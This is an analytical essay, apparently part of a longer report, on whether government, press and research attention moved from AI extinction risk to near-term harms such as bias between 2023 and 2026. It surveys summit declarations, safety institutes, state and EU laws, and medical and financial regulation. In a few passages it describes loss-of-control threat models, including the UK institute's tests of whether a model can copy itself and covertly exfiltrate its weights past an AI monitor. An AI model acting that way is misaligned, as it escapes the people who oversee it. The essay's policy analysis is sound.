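Stories about extinction do not appear to have dominated news coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risks ranked fifth of six categories in news coverage across 27 countries, behind societal, legal, cognitive and content-safety risks and ahead of environmental ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covered six countries, found that journalists concentrated on tangible harms more than researchers did. Misinformation, for instance, was more prominent in the news than in academic papers, where it ranked seventh among risks.

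Both studies describe journalists' overall coverage, not how it changed. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports that in Sweden, articles about short-term risks increased more after ChatGPT's release than articles about long-term risks. One of its tables counts 31 articles about short-term risks and 11 about long-term risks, and most of the articles in the study had no central argument about risk. These numbers are small and come from one country, but they suggest that press coverage of near-term harms was growing alongside coverage of existential risk.

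*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) covers a much larger set of 5,846 articles from around the time of ChatGPT's launch. The share containing language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, but this count doesn't separate extinction from present harms. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" without saying which risks they meant, so a reader couldn't have sorted every article into one category or the other.

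Near-term harms may lose more coverage to industry news, such as product launches, than to stories about extinction. Weiss-Blatt has documented journalists' taste for extinction stories, which she thinks diverts attention from discrimination and environmental harm. But the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites several studies that found that industry leads the coverage and critical voices are far from dominating it.

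No one seems to have published a year-by-year count, up to 2026, that separates coverage of existential risk from coverage of near-term harms, so anyone who says that newspapers moved from the first to the second in 2024 is relying on an impression.

### What researchers published

The data on research papers are better. Silva used AI models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 160 (1.5%) in 2023, 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Papers on AI ethics, which covers discrimination, privacy and similar harms, outnumbered safety papers until 2025. They rose from 318 to 1,213 over the whole period, and their share stayed between about 5% and 7%.

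This is poor evidence of crowding out. Safety's share grew by nearly six percentage points, and if ethics had lost that much, there would be almost no ethics papers left. Most of the growth must have come from the share held by other machine-learning research. Ethics may have been crowded out slightly at the large technical conferences, where its share of papers had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. A count of papers also can't show what the new safety researchers would have studied otherwise.

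Few of the 2,182 safety papers are mainly about existential risk. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red teaming and alignment training account for 72% of them. Silva found only 28 papers, or 1.3%, whose main subject was control, deceptive scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. That is a narrow definition of research on catastrophe, but adding the 113 papers on supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors and the 37 on the theory of goal-directed agents brings the total to only 178, or 8%. Some of the interpretability researchers were presumably worried about losing control too, but classifying papers by subject doesn't show why researchers wrote them.

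The classification is fairly reliable. A second model agreed with the first for 98% of papers on whether to keep them as safety or ethics research, and for 85% on whether the concern was central. Silva left out workshops, journals and preprints, where a good deal of work on catastrophic risk appears.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition of safety and found the two fields almost equal in size. Of 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both. They describe the distraction hypothesis as a dispute over limited talent, funding and attention, and report that 83.1% of collaborations took place within one camp. The last figure overstates the divide, because it covers only authors with at least two papers, and Roytburg and Miller found that 51%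 of those authors had done work that touched on both fields. Two groups can also work separately without taking talent, funding or attention from each other.

### Whether anyone has to choose

Many people in the debate reject the choice between present and future harms. Brauner and Chan argued in Time (*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, 2023) that taking doomsday risks seriously was no reason to stop discussing present harms. Gilardi drew a similar lesson from his experiments, saying that public debate shouldn't be "either-or" (University of Zurich, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*).

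Arnold and Toner made the political case in August 2024. They thought the feud itself did more damage than either side's priorities, because it left the field to lobbyists who wanted no rules of any kind. A manifesto popular among Silicon Valley investors, they noted, listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" together under the heading "The Enemy". They proposed policies that both camps could support for their own reasons:

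- more AI expertise in government
- better methods for measuring what models can do
- independent audits
- a public system for recording AI incidents
- disclosure rules for high-stakes systems
- clear liability when AI causes harm

The list doesn't remove every conflict, since auditors have limited hours and someone must decide which tests they run first.

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, took a more mixed position in September 2025. Loi and colleagues wrote on its behalf that it took long-term risks seriously and that work on those risks and work on present harms could in theory inform each other. But they thought longtermist reasoning made this impossible in practice, because one framework "is designed to override the other". They argued that a longtermist multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people,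 and no present harm can outweigh the result.

That is a fair objection to strict longtermism, but people can fear extinction without giving any weight to people not yet born. The objection still partly applies, because someone who sets priorities only by expected deaths among people alive today would put extinction far ahead of biased lending. It applies less to Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors, who refused to rank present harms below future ones.

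Loi and colleagues also described how money could influence legislation. In 2022, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about existential risk had access to the Senate. According to Arnold and Toner, however, the senators' work ended in a document with few concrete recommendations apart from more investment in AI, which is hardly what people worried about extinction would want.

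Another AlgorithmWatch article, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, describes a politician who praised American companies' voluntary rules seconds after citing the warning about extinction. Some months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The order of events fits the distraction hypothesis but also fits ordinary lobbying by companies that wanted weaker rules.

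Critics, including Lennard, were still arguing in 2026 that talk of extinction crowds out present harms. In November, Silva argued more specifically that the safety movement has shifted political attention towards existential threats and, through its definition of safety, decides whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts mentions Black communities, and only 11% mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts.

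Silva finds the same pattern in AI companies' own rules. Most of their safety frameworks set thresholds at which the company must act on weapons, hacking and loss of control, but set none for racial discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. A survey experiment on the public can't refute this point, because it concerns what companies test for, not what people worry about. But companies may deal with discrimination under other policies, and Silva doesn't show that they would have set thresholds for it if nobody had warned them about extinction.

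## What governments and summits put on the agenda

Silva and Tegmark disagree about which way governments' attention moved. Official texts are one way to check, because governments negotiate the wording and publish it with a date and a list of signatories. But signing a declaration commits a government to very little, so what its agencies test and its laws require are better evidence of what it takes seriously.

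### The summit declarations

Britain designed the Bletchley summit of November 2023 around the most serious risks from AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* sets out two subjects, misuse and loss of control, and points to work on other harms elsewhere, such as at the OECD.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", but did not mention extinction. They attributed substantial risks to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also listed fairness, bias and privacy among issues that were all "critically important", so even at the summit most closely associated with catastrophe, governments did not choose between catastrophic risks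 and near-term harms. The signatories promised to study the risks together and develop policies at home, but did not commit to any particular rule.

The next day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with ten companies, backed a separate statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China had signed the declaration but did not join the testing statement.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two texts that give opposite impressions of whether governments were still focused on catastrophic risks. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). It treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and mentions neither catastrophe nor loss of control. Someone who read only this text could conclude that governments had stopped focusing on these risks within six months.

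A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a statement that expressed much more concern. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it with the other Seoul documents. The ministers recognised "severe risks" from models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and from models able or prone to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the statement did not use the word "catastrophic", but it described loss of control more specifically.

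Before the next summit, in France, the ministers also hoped to develop proposals for the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. China attended their session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The UK government announced that sixteen companies had also promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider risks unmanageable.

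The agenda changed at the Paris summit in February 2025. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed a statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) committing them to narrow digital divides, study AI's effects on jobs, and make AI sustainable. The only risks they named were those to "information integrity". They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not mention the thresholds that ministers had promised to work on before Paris.

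The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that Washington gave no immediate reason and that a British spokesperson cited the national interest. Vice-President JD Vance had told the summit he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain later complained that the statement did too little on national security. Britain's refusal was therefore partly about a concern close to catastrophic risk, but the two countries weren't jointly protesting the statement's omission of that risk.

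By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, near-term harms had largely disappeared from the declaration too. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund as endorsing it. The declaration covers access to AI, skills, energy efficiency, science and growth, and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It doesn't use the word "risk" or mention bias, disinformation or privacy, and it discusses work mainly in terms of training.

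In 2026 the signatories wrote that deepening understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". This looks like a softened version of a sentence in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, where they wrote that it was "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks".

Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The declaration contains hardly any global governance, so the United States could sign it even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had said at the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026).

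| Text | Worst harm named | Loss of control | US | UK | China | Uses of "risk" or "risks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm | Named | Signed | Signed | Signed | 18 |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | None | Not named | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | 4 |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | "Severe risks", including weapons | Named in detail | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | 22 |
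| Paris, February 2025 | Damage to information integrity | Not named | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed | 1 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | Not named | Signed | Signed | Signed | 0 |

The fall from 18 to zero is too large to be an accident of drafting, even though word counts are crude and the ministers' statement is longer than the others. The summits dropped catastrophic risk between May 2024 and February 2025, later than the commentators at Davos thought. Only Paris fits the idea of a shift to near-term harms at all well, and by New Delhi the signatories were mostly discussing benefits.

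### The safety institutes change their names

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for its early tests: abilities that help criminals and other attackers, effects on society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. Effects on society included biased outputs, privacy harms and "systemic discrimination". The institute would not regulate companies or certify any model as safe.

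On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Many people took this as a retreat from catastrophic risk. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, treated the change as a significant shift in Britain's approach to safety.

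The AI Security Institute's later work doesn't support that reading. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) cited the international safety report and told Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. In May the institute published *Our Research Agenda*, which describes a team investigating whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm on their own or permanently escape human control. The team had built 50 tasks to test the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, a model doing a legitimate job must also smuggle out the file of numbers that makes up an AI model without another AI system noticing.

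By November 2026 the AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it still listed alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas. It also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund launched in 2025. The institute and its partners awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in the fund's first round.

The institute gave up work on bias, a near-term harm. Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on", and that other parts of his department dealt with bias. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the founding document, which promised tests for biased outputs and discrimination. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported the alarm this caused. But attention to near-term harms did not fall overall, because the new team was to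 study crimes including fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Loss of control also stayed on the institute's agenda.

The American change went further, at least on paper. The US AI Safety Institute's remit had included testing models for emerging risks and developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess rival countries' AI, and resist foreign regulation of American companies. Loss of control isn't among the listed risks, and "demonstrable" seems to exclude a danger that nobody has yet seen on a large scale.

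Observers disagreed about how much changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the renaming as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

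Events since then fit MacKenzie's view better on testing and Carvao's better on its purpose. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The developers may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, which makes it easier to find out what a model can do. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The government therefore now tests models from more companies than it did under Biden, and it gives national security as the reason.

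### Biden's executive order and its repeal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, instructed agencies to address near-term harms such as discrimination in housing and public benefits. It also used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results.

The duty applied provisionally to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations, more than any company was known to have used by then. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The American order, issued a few days before the Bletchley summit, defined the models it was concerned with partly by whether they might evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", carry out powerful cyberattacks, or help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction.

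President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending its reporting duties and its instructions on discrimination. Three days later he ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. But his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and for more research on making AI systems understandable and controllable. Federal policy still addressed catastrophic risk, but less than before, and its attention to near-term harms such as discrimination fell at least as much.

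### The European Union's two tracks

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets separate duties for the two kinds of risk. One set depends on how people use a system. High-risk uses include hiring, education, policing, and some medical devices and credit decisions. Providers of systems for these uses must manage risks, check their data and make human oversight possible. The Act also bans a few uses, such as social scoring.

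The other set applies to general-purpose models, regardless of their use. The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble repeats almost exactly Bletchley's phrase about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 requires signatories always to assess four risks, including loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

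The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Its duties for high-risk uses were due a year later, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment also addressed a near-term harm by banning apps that make fake nude images of people. Overall, though, the EU's timing was the opposite of a shift from extinction to everyday harms, because it delayed its main protections against biased hiring systems while companies were already subject to its rules on catastrophic risk.

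### SB 1047

California came closest to a strict American law on catastrophe. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and it passed the legislature that August. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as well as some expensive modifications of them. The bill was about *critical harm*, which it defined through four routes:

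- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The third route is the closest to loss of control, though a model could qualify that way even if people could still stop it. None of the four routes requires a threat to humanity's survival.

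Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down fully, hire independent auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's attorney general could have sued them, and employees who reported problems would have had legal protection.

Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported the bill. Supporters argued that it mostly required companies to do what they had already promised in Seoul, and that $100 million was far more than a start-up could afford. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to punish companies before any harm had occurred. After Wiener made several of these changes, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

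OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, as did Ng, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several Democratic members of Congress. OpenAI said the federal government should set rules about national security. Li and others feared the bill would harm open models. A company that publishes a model can't switch off copies on other people's computers and can hardly foresee everything people will do with them. To address this, the bill's drafters limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but developers could still worry about being sued over what others built. Critics also pointed out that the amount of computation used in training is a poor measure of danger, since a small model built for biology could be more dangerous than a huge one built for conversation.

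Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, citing that last point. He wrote that looking only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that the bill ignored whether people would use a system for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In the month before the veto, he signed 17 other AI bills, several about deepfakes.

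This is the strongest single piece of evidence for a shift towards near-term harms, because the same governor signed laws on those harms and vetoed the bill on catastrophic ones. But he objected to the bill's design more than to its subject, as his actions the following year confirmed.

### The laws that followed

Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise him on frontier AI. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53. It defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. The last of these describes loss of control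 more plainly than anything in SB 1047.

California's law still addresses the danger of catastrophe, but the duties it imposes are much lighter. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical incidents within 15 days. The law drops the requirements to be able to shut a model down and to undergo audits, which removes most of the means of forcing a company to prevent a catastrophe.

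New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

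Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An important part of SB 1047 thus became law in another state less than two years after the veto.

The states acted despite pressure from Washington. In 2025 Republicans tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but Illinois still passed its law.

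### Government action in 2026

The Trump administration took up frontier AI again in June 2026, after a year and a half of removing rules. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licence. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the outcome as licensing in practice.

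This was a stronger intervention than any under Biden, whose order made companies report on their models but never took one off the market. The danger officials had in mind is less clear. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework. Export controls are a natural tool against foreign hackers and rival states, but they would do little against a model that escapes its developer.

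Loss of control did return to diplomacy, though in vague terms. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two countries had agreed that month to begin talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without details, while according to the Chinese account AI should stay "always under human control".

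US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the American and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). The two most important governments in AI are discussing control again, but they have committed to less in writing than they did at Bletchley.

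Other governments moved in the same direction that month. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. But they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). Even if the promises are weak, they mark a change of emphasis for France, which hosted the 2025 summit whose statement left out catastrophe. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November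 2026).

Legislators had also become more willing to talk about the worst cases. In September 2025 the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced systems for federal tests, including tests for loss of control. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a campaign by the group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI, and the campaign's text cites the risk of extinction. The campaign recruited these supporters, and their number doesn't show how often members raise extinction in debate. Solender's September 2026 report of panic in Congress is even weaker evidence because it describes a mood.

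### Why the agenda moved

A change in expert opinion explains very little of this, because the AI Impacts surveys don't suggest that the typical researcher had become less worried. The diplomats who left catastrophe out of the Paris summit statement also had a current scientific account of it, because governments had received the first full edition of the international safety report, with its section on loss of control, only weeks earlier.

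The election best explains the American repeal, which Trump had promised during his campaign and carried out within hours of taking office. Britain's election explains less about the renaming of its institute. The Labour government elected in July 2024 had planned binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced them when it renamed the institute in February 2025. It kept the institute's work on loss of control, which suggests that ministers changed how they presented the danger more than what they believed about it. "Security" was also an easier word to use in Washington, where "safety" had become associated with Biden and, according to Lutnick, with censorship.

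The hosts influenced the summits' agendas. Britain wanted a meeting about frontier risks, France wanted investment and India wanted wider access to AI. The number of countries also grew from 28 to 90, and a text that 90 governments will endorse tends to be bland. The number of countries can't be the whole explanation, since the 27 at the ministers' session in Seoul agreed on a sharper text than the ten in the leaders' session.

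Competition with China helped shape the agenda from early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones a few weeks before the Paris summit. At first this competition was an argument against rules that might slow American companies down. By 2026 it was a reason to control who could use their models, and it had led the American and Chinese governments to hold talks about incidents that neither could manage alone. Competition can push governments toward restrictions or away from them, so it explains why they treated catastrophic risk as a national security issue better than it explains whether the risk was on the agenda.

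Industry lobbying had its clearest effect in California, where the companies that fought SB 1047 got a much weaker law in SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. The RAISE Act still became law, and Illinois brought back audits. Lobbying seems to have done more to reduce companies' obligations on catastrophic risk than to stop legislators from addressing it.

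The return in 2026 began before the events that drew the most attention. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and three months before Coxon resigned. The most likely reason for the return is that models were getting more capable, especially at hacking, which officials already treated as a national security matter. But the later events probably helped bring human control back into the talks with China and the Paris Call, neither of which had much to do with export controls.

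## AI rules in medicine and finance

Most regulators in medicine and finance started working on AI years before ChatGPT. In 2026, the hacking abilities that brought frontier AI back onto governments' agenda also alarmed bank supervisors, and by that summer financial supervisors were describing frontier AI as a danger to the whole financial system. This is evidence against the claim that attention moved from extinction to practical AI in medicine and finance. If it had, regulators in the two sectors should have taken up AI in about 2024 and had little to do with catastrophic risks since.

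### Medical devices that use AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first AI-enabled medical device in 1995 and only ten in the first decade, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. It authorised 253 in 2024. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) puts the total at 1,614 by September 2026. Most of these devices help doctors read scans, and AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study that found few devices in many other busy specialties. The totals depend on what companies submit, so they are better evidence of the agency's workload than of how worried its officials are about AI.

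The FDA tries to prevent harm from diagnostic programs that work well on the patients their makers tested but badly on others. Suppose a company tests a program for spotting skin cancer, and 95% of the cancers in its test images are on light skin. The program finds 90% of those but only 60% of the cancers on dark skin. Its overall score is still 88.5%, so a hospital with many dark-skinned patients could install it without knowing that it will miss two in five cancers on dark skin. Reporting results separately for each group would reveal the problem.

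About 96% of the devices on the FDA's list reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. This is much quicker than proving safety and effectiveness from scratch, but the older device may have had the same weakness.

Makers can also retrain machine-learning software after authorisation, which raises a problem that a hip implant doesn't. In April 2019 the FDA proposed that companies describe their planned changes in advance, along with the tests each new version must pass. Congress wrote this approach into law in December 2022, and the agency finished its guidance two years later. A company could promise, for example, to retrain its program on images from a new scanner and release the new version only if it found as many cancers as before in every patient group.

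By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, The Medical Futurist reports. That finding depends partly on what makers disclose. The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* encourages them to provide information to help the agency identify devices containing language models in future. Still, the long growth in medical AI has mostly involved narrow programs that read images, which have a separate history from the systems Hinton warned about.

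Guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO) fits the claim of a shift more closely. Published on 18 January 2024, during the Davos meeting, it covers large multimodal models, which can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images. The WHO warned that these models could give false or incomplete answers and that health workers might trust them too readily. It asked governments to have independent auditors examine models used on a large scale after their release, and to publish the results broken down by age, race or disability.

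But the WHO had already published general principles for AI in health in June 2021, and the new guidance extended them to a product that hospitals had begun to try. The success of ChatGPT is enough to explain the timing, even if fears of extinction had not declined.

### Rules for banks' models

Banks use models to estimate, for instance, how likely a borrower is to repay. *Model risk* is the risk of losses or bad decisions because a model is wrong or someone uses it for the wrong purpose. A lender might build a credit model on data from ten years of economic growth and find in the next recession that three times as many borrowers default as the model predicted.

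The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued broader guidance. They said that people who had not built a model should test it before the bank relied on it and keep checking it afterwards.

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced that guidance, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains. The new version is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it leaves out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance. The agencies plan to ask banks and others for information about the use of AI, including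 generative and agentic AI.

In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a discussion paper on AI in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* also cites the model risk principles that the Bank's regulatory arm issued in May 2023, after consulting on them the previous summer.

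Checking models one bank at a time can miss dangers that arise from how banks interact. Suppose twenty lenders hold the same bonds and judge their risk with similar models, trained on similar data. The price falls by 3%, and every model recommends selling. The sales push the price down by 10%, which leads other investors to sell as well. Each model may have measured its own bank's risk accurately, but none accounted for the other nineteen recommending a sale at the same time.

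Spotting this requires looking at the whole market. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published its first report on AI in November 2017. The FSB was already concerned that firms would come to depend on the same few technology suppliers. In October 2021, economists at the International Monetary Fund warned specifically about herding, in which similar models lead firms to behave alike.

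The FSB returned to the subject in a November 2024 report, which listed correlated trading, dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks and badly governed models among AI's main threats to financial stability. The report, published six months after Axios declared the doomers beaten, also mentioned misaligned AI systems that act outside legal and ethical limits, a modest form of the worry about losing control of AI.

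### Which work came first

| Authority | Before ChatGPT | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | First AI device, 1995; proposal on software that changes, 2019 | Final guidance on planned changes, December 2024 |
| WHO | Principles for AI in health, 2021 | Guidance on large multimodal models, January 2024 |
| US bank supervisors | Credit-scoring guidance, 1997; model-risk guidance, 2011 | Replacement guidance, April 2026 |
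| Bank of England | Discussion paper on AI, October 2022 | Model-risk principles, May 2023 |
| FSB | First report on AI, 2017 | Second major report, November 2024 |
| European Union | Proposal for the AI Act, April 2021 | Act in force, August 2024 |

Every authority in the table began its work before the pause letter, so a retreat from the warnings of 2023 can't have prompted that work. The European Commission's 2021 proposal already treated credit scoring and many medical devices as high-risk uses. As Jurgens said at Davos, finance and healthcare had rules that regulators could adapt.

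The dates don't rule out that some of the later work gained staff or money as interest in practical AI grew. But these agencies did not have to give up work on extinction to do it. An FDA reviewer who checks software for reading mammograms would not otherwise have spent 2023 working on the control of superintelligence. Different officials had been working on different problems all along, though a newspaper reader who heard about extinction one year and AI in hospitals the next might reasonably have thought the subject had changed.

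### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that judge a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, also counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, according to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*.

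The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the new dates will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A private lender could therefore install a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and run it for years without its maker having to comply, though data protection and discrimination law would still apply.

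The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the changes to delays in both the technical standards that companies need in order to comply and the national bodies that would check them. Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the same aim of having standards ready first and records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Late standards are more an administrative failure than a sign that legislators had stopped caring about biased lending. The amendment even helps in one respect, by letting more companies process sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, although it doesn't oblige them to look for any.

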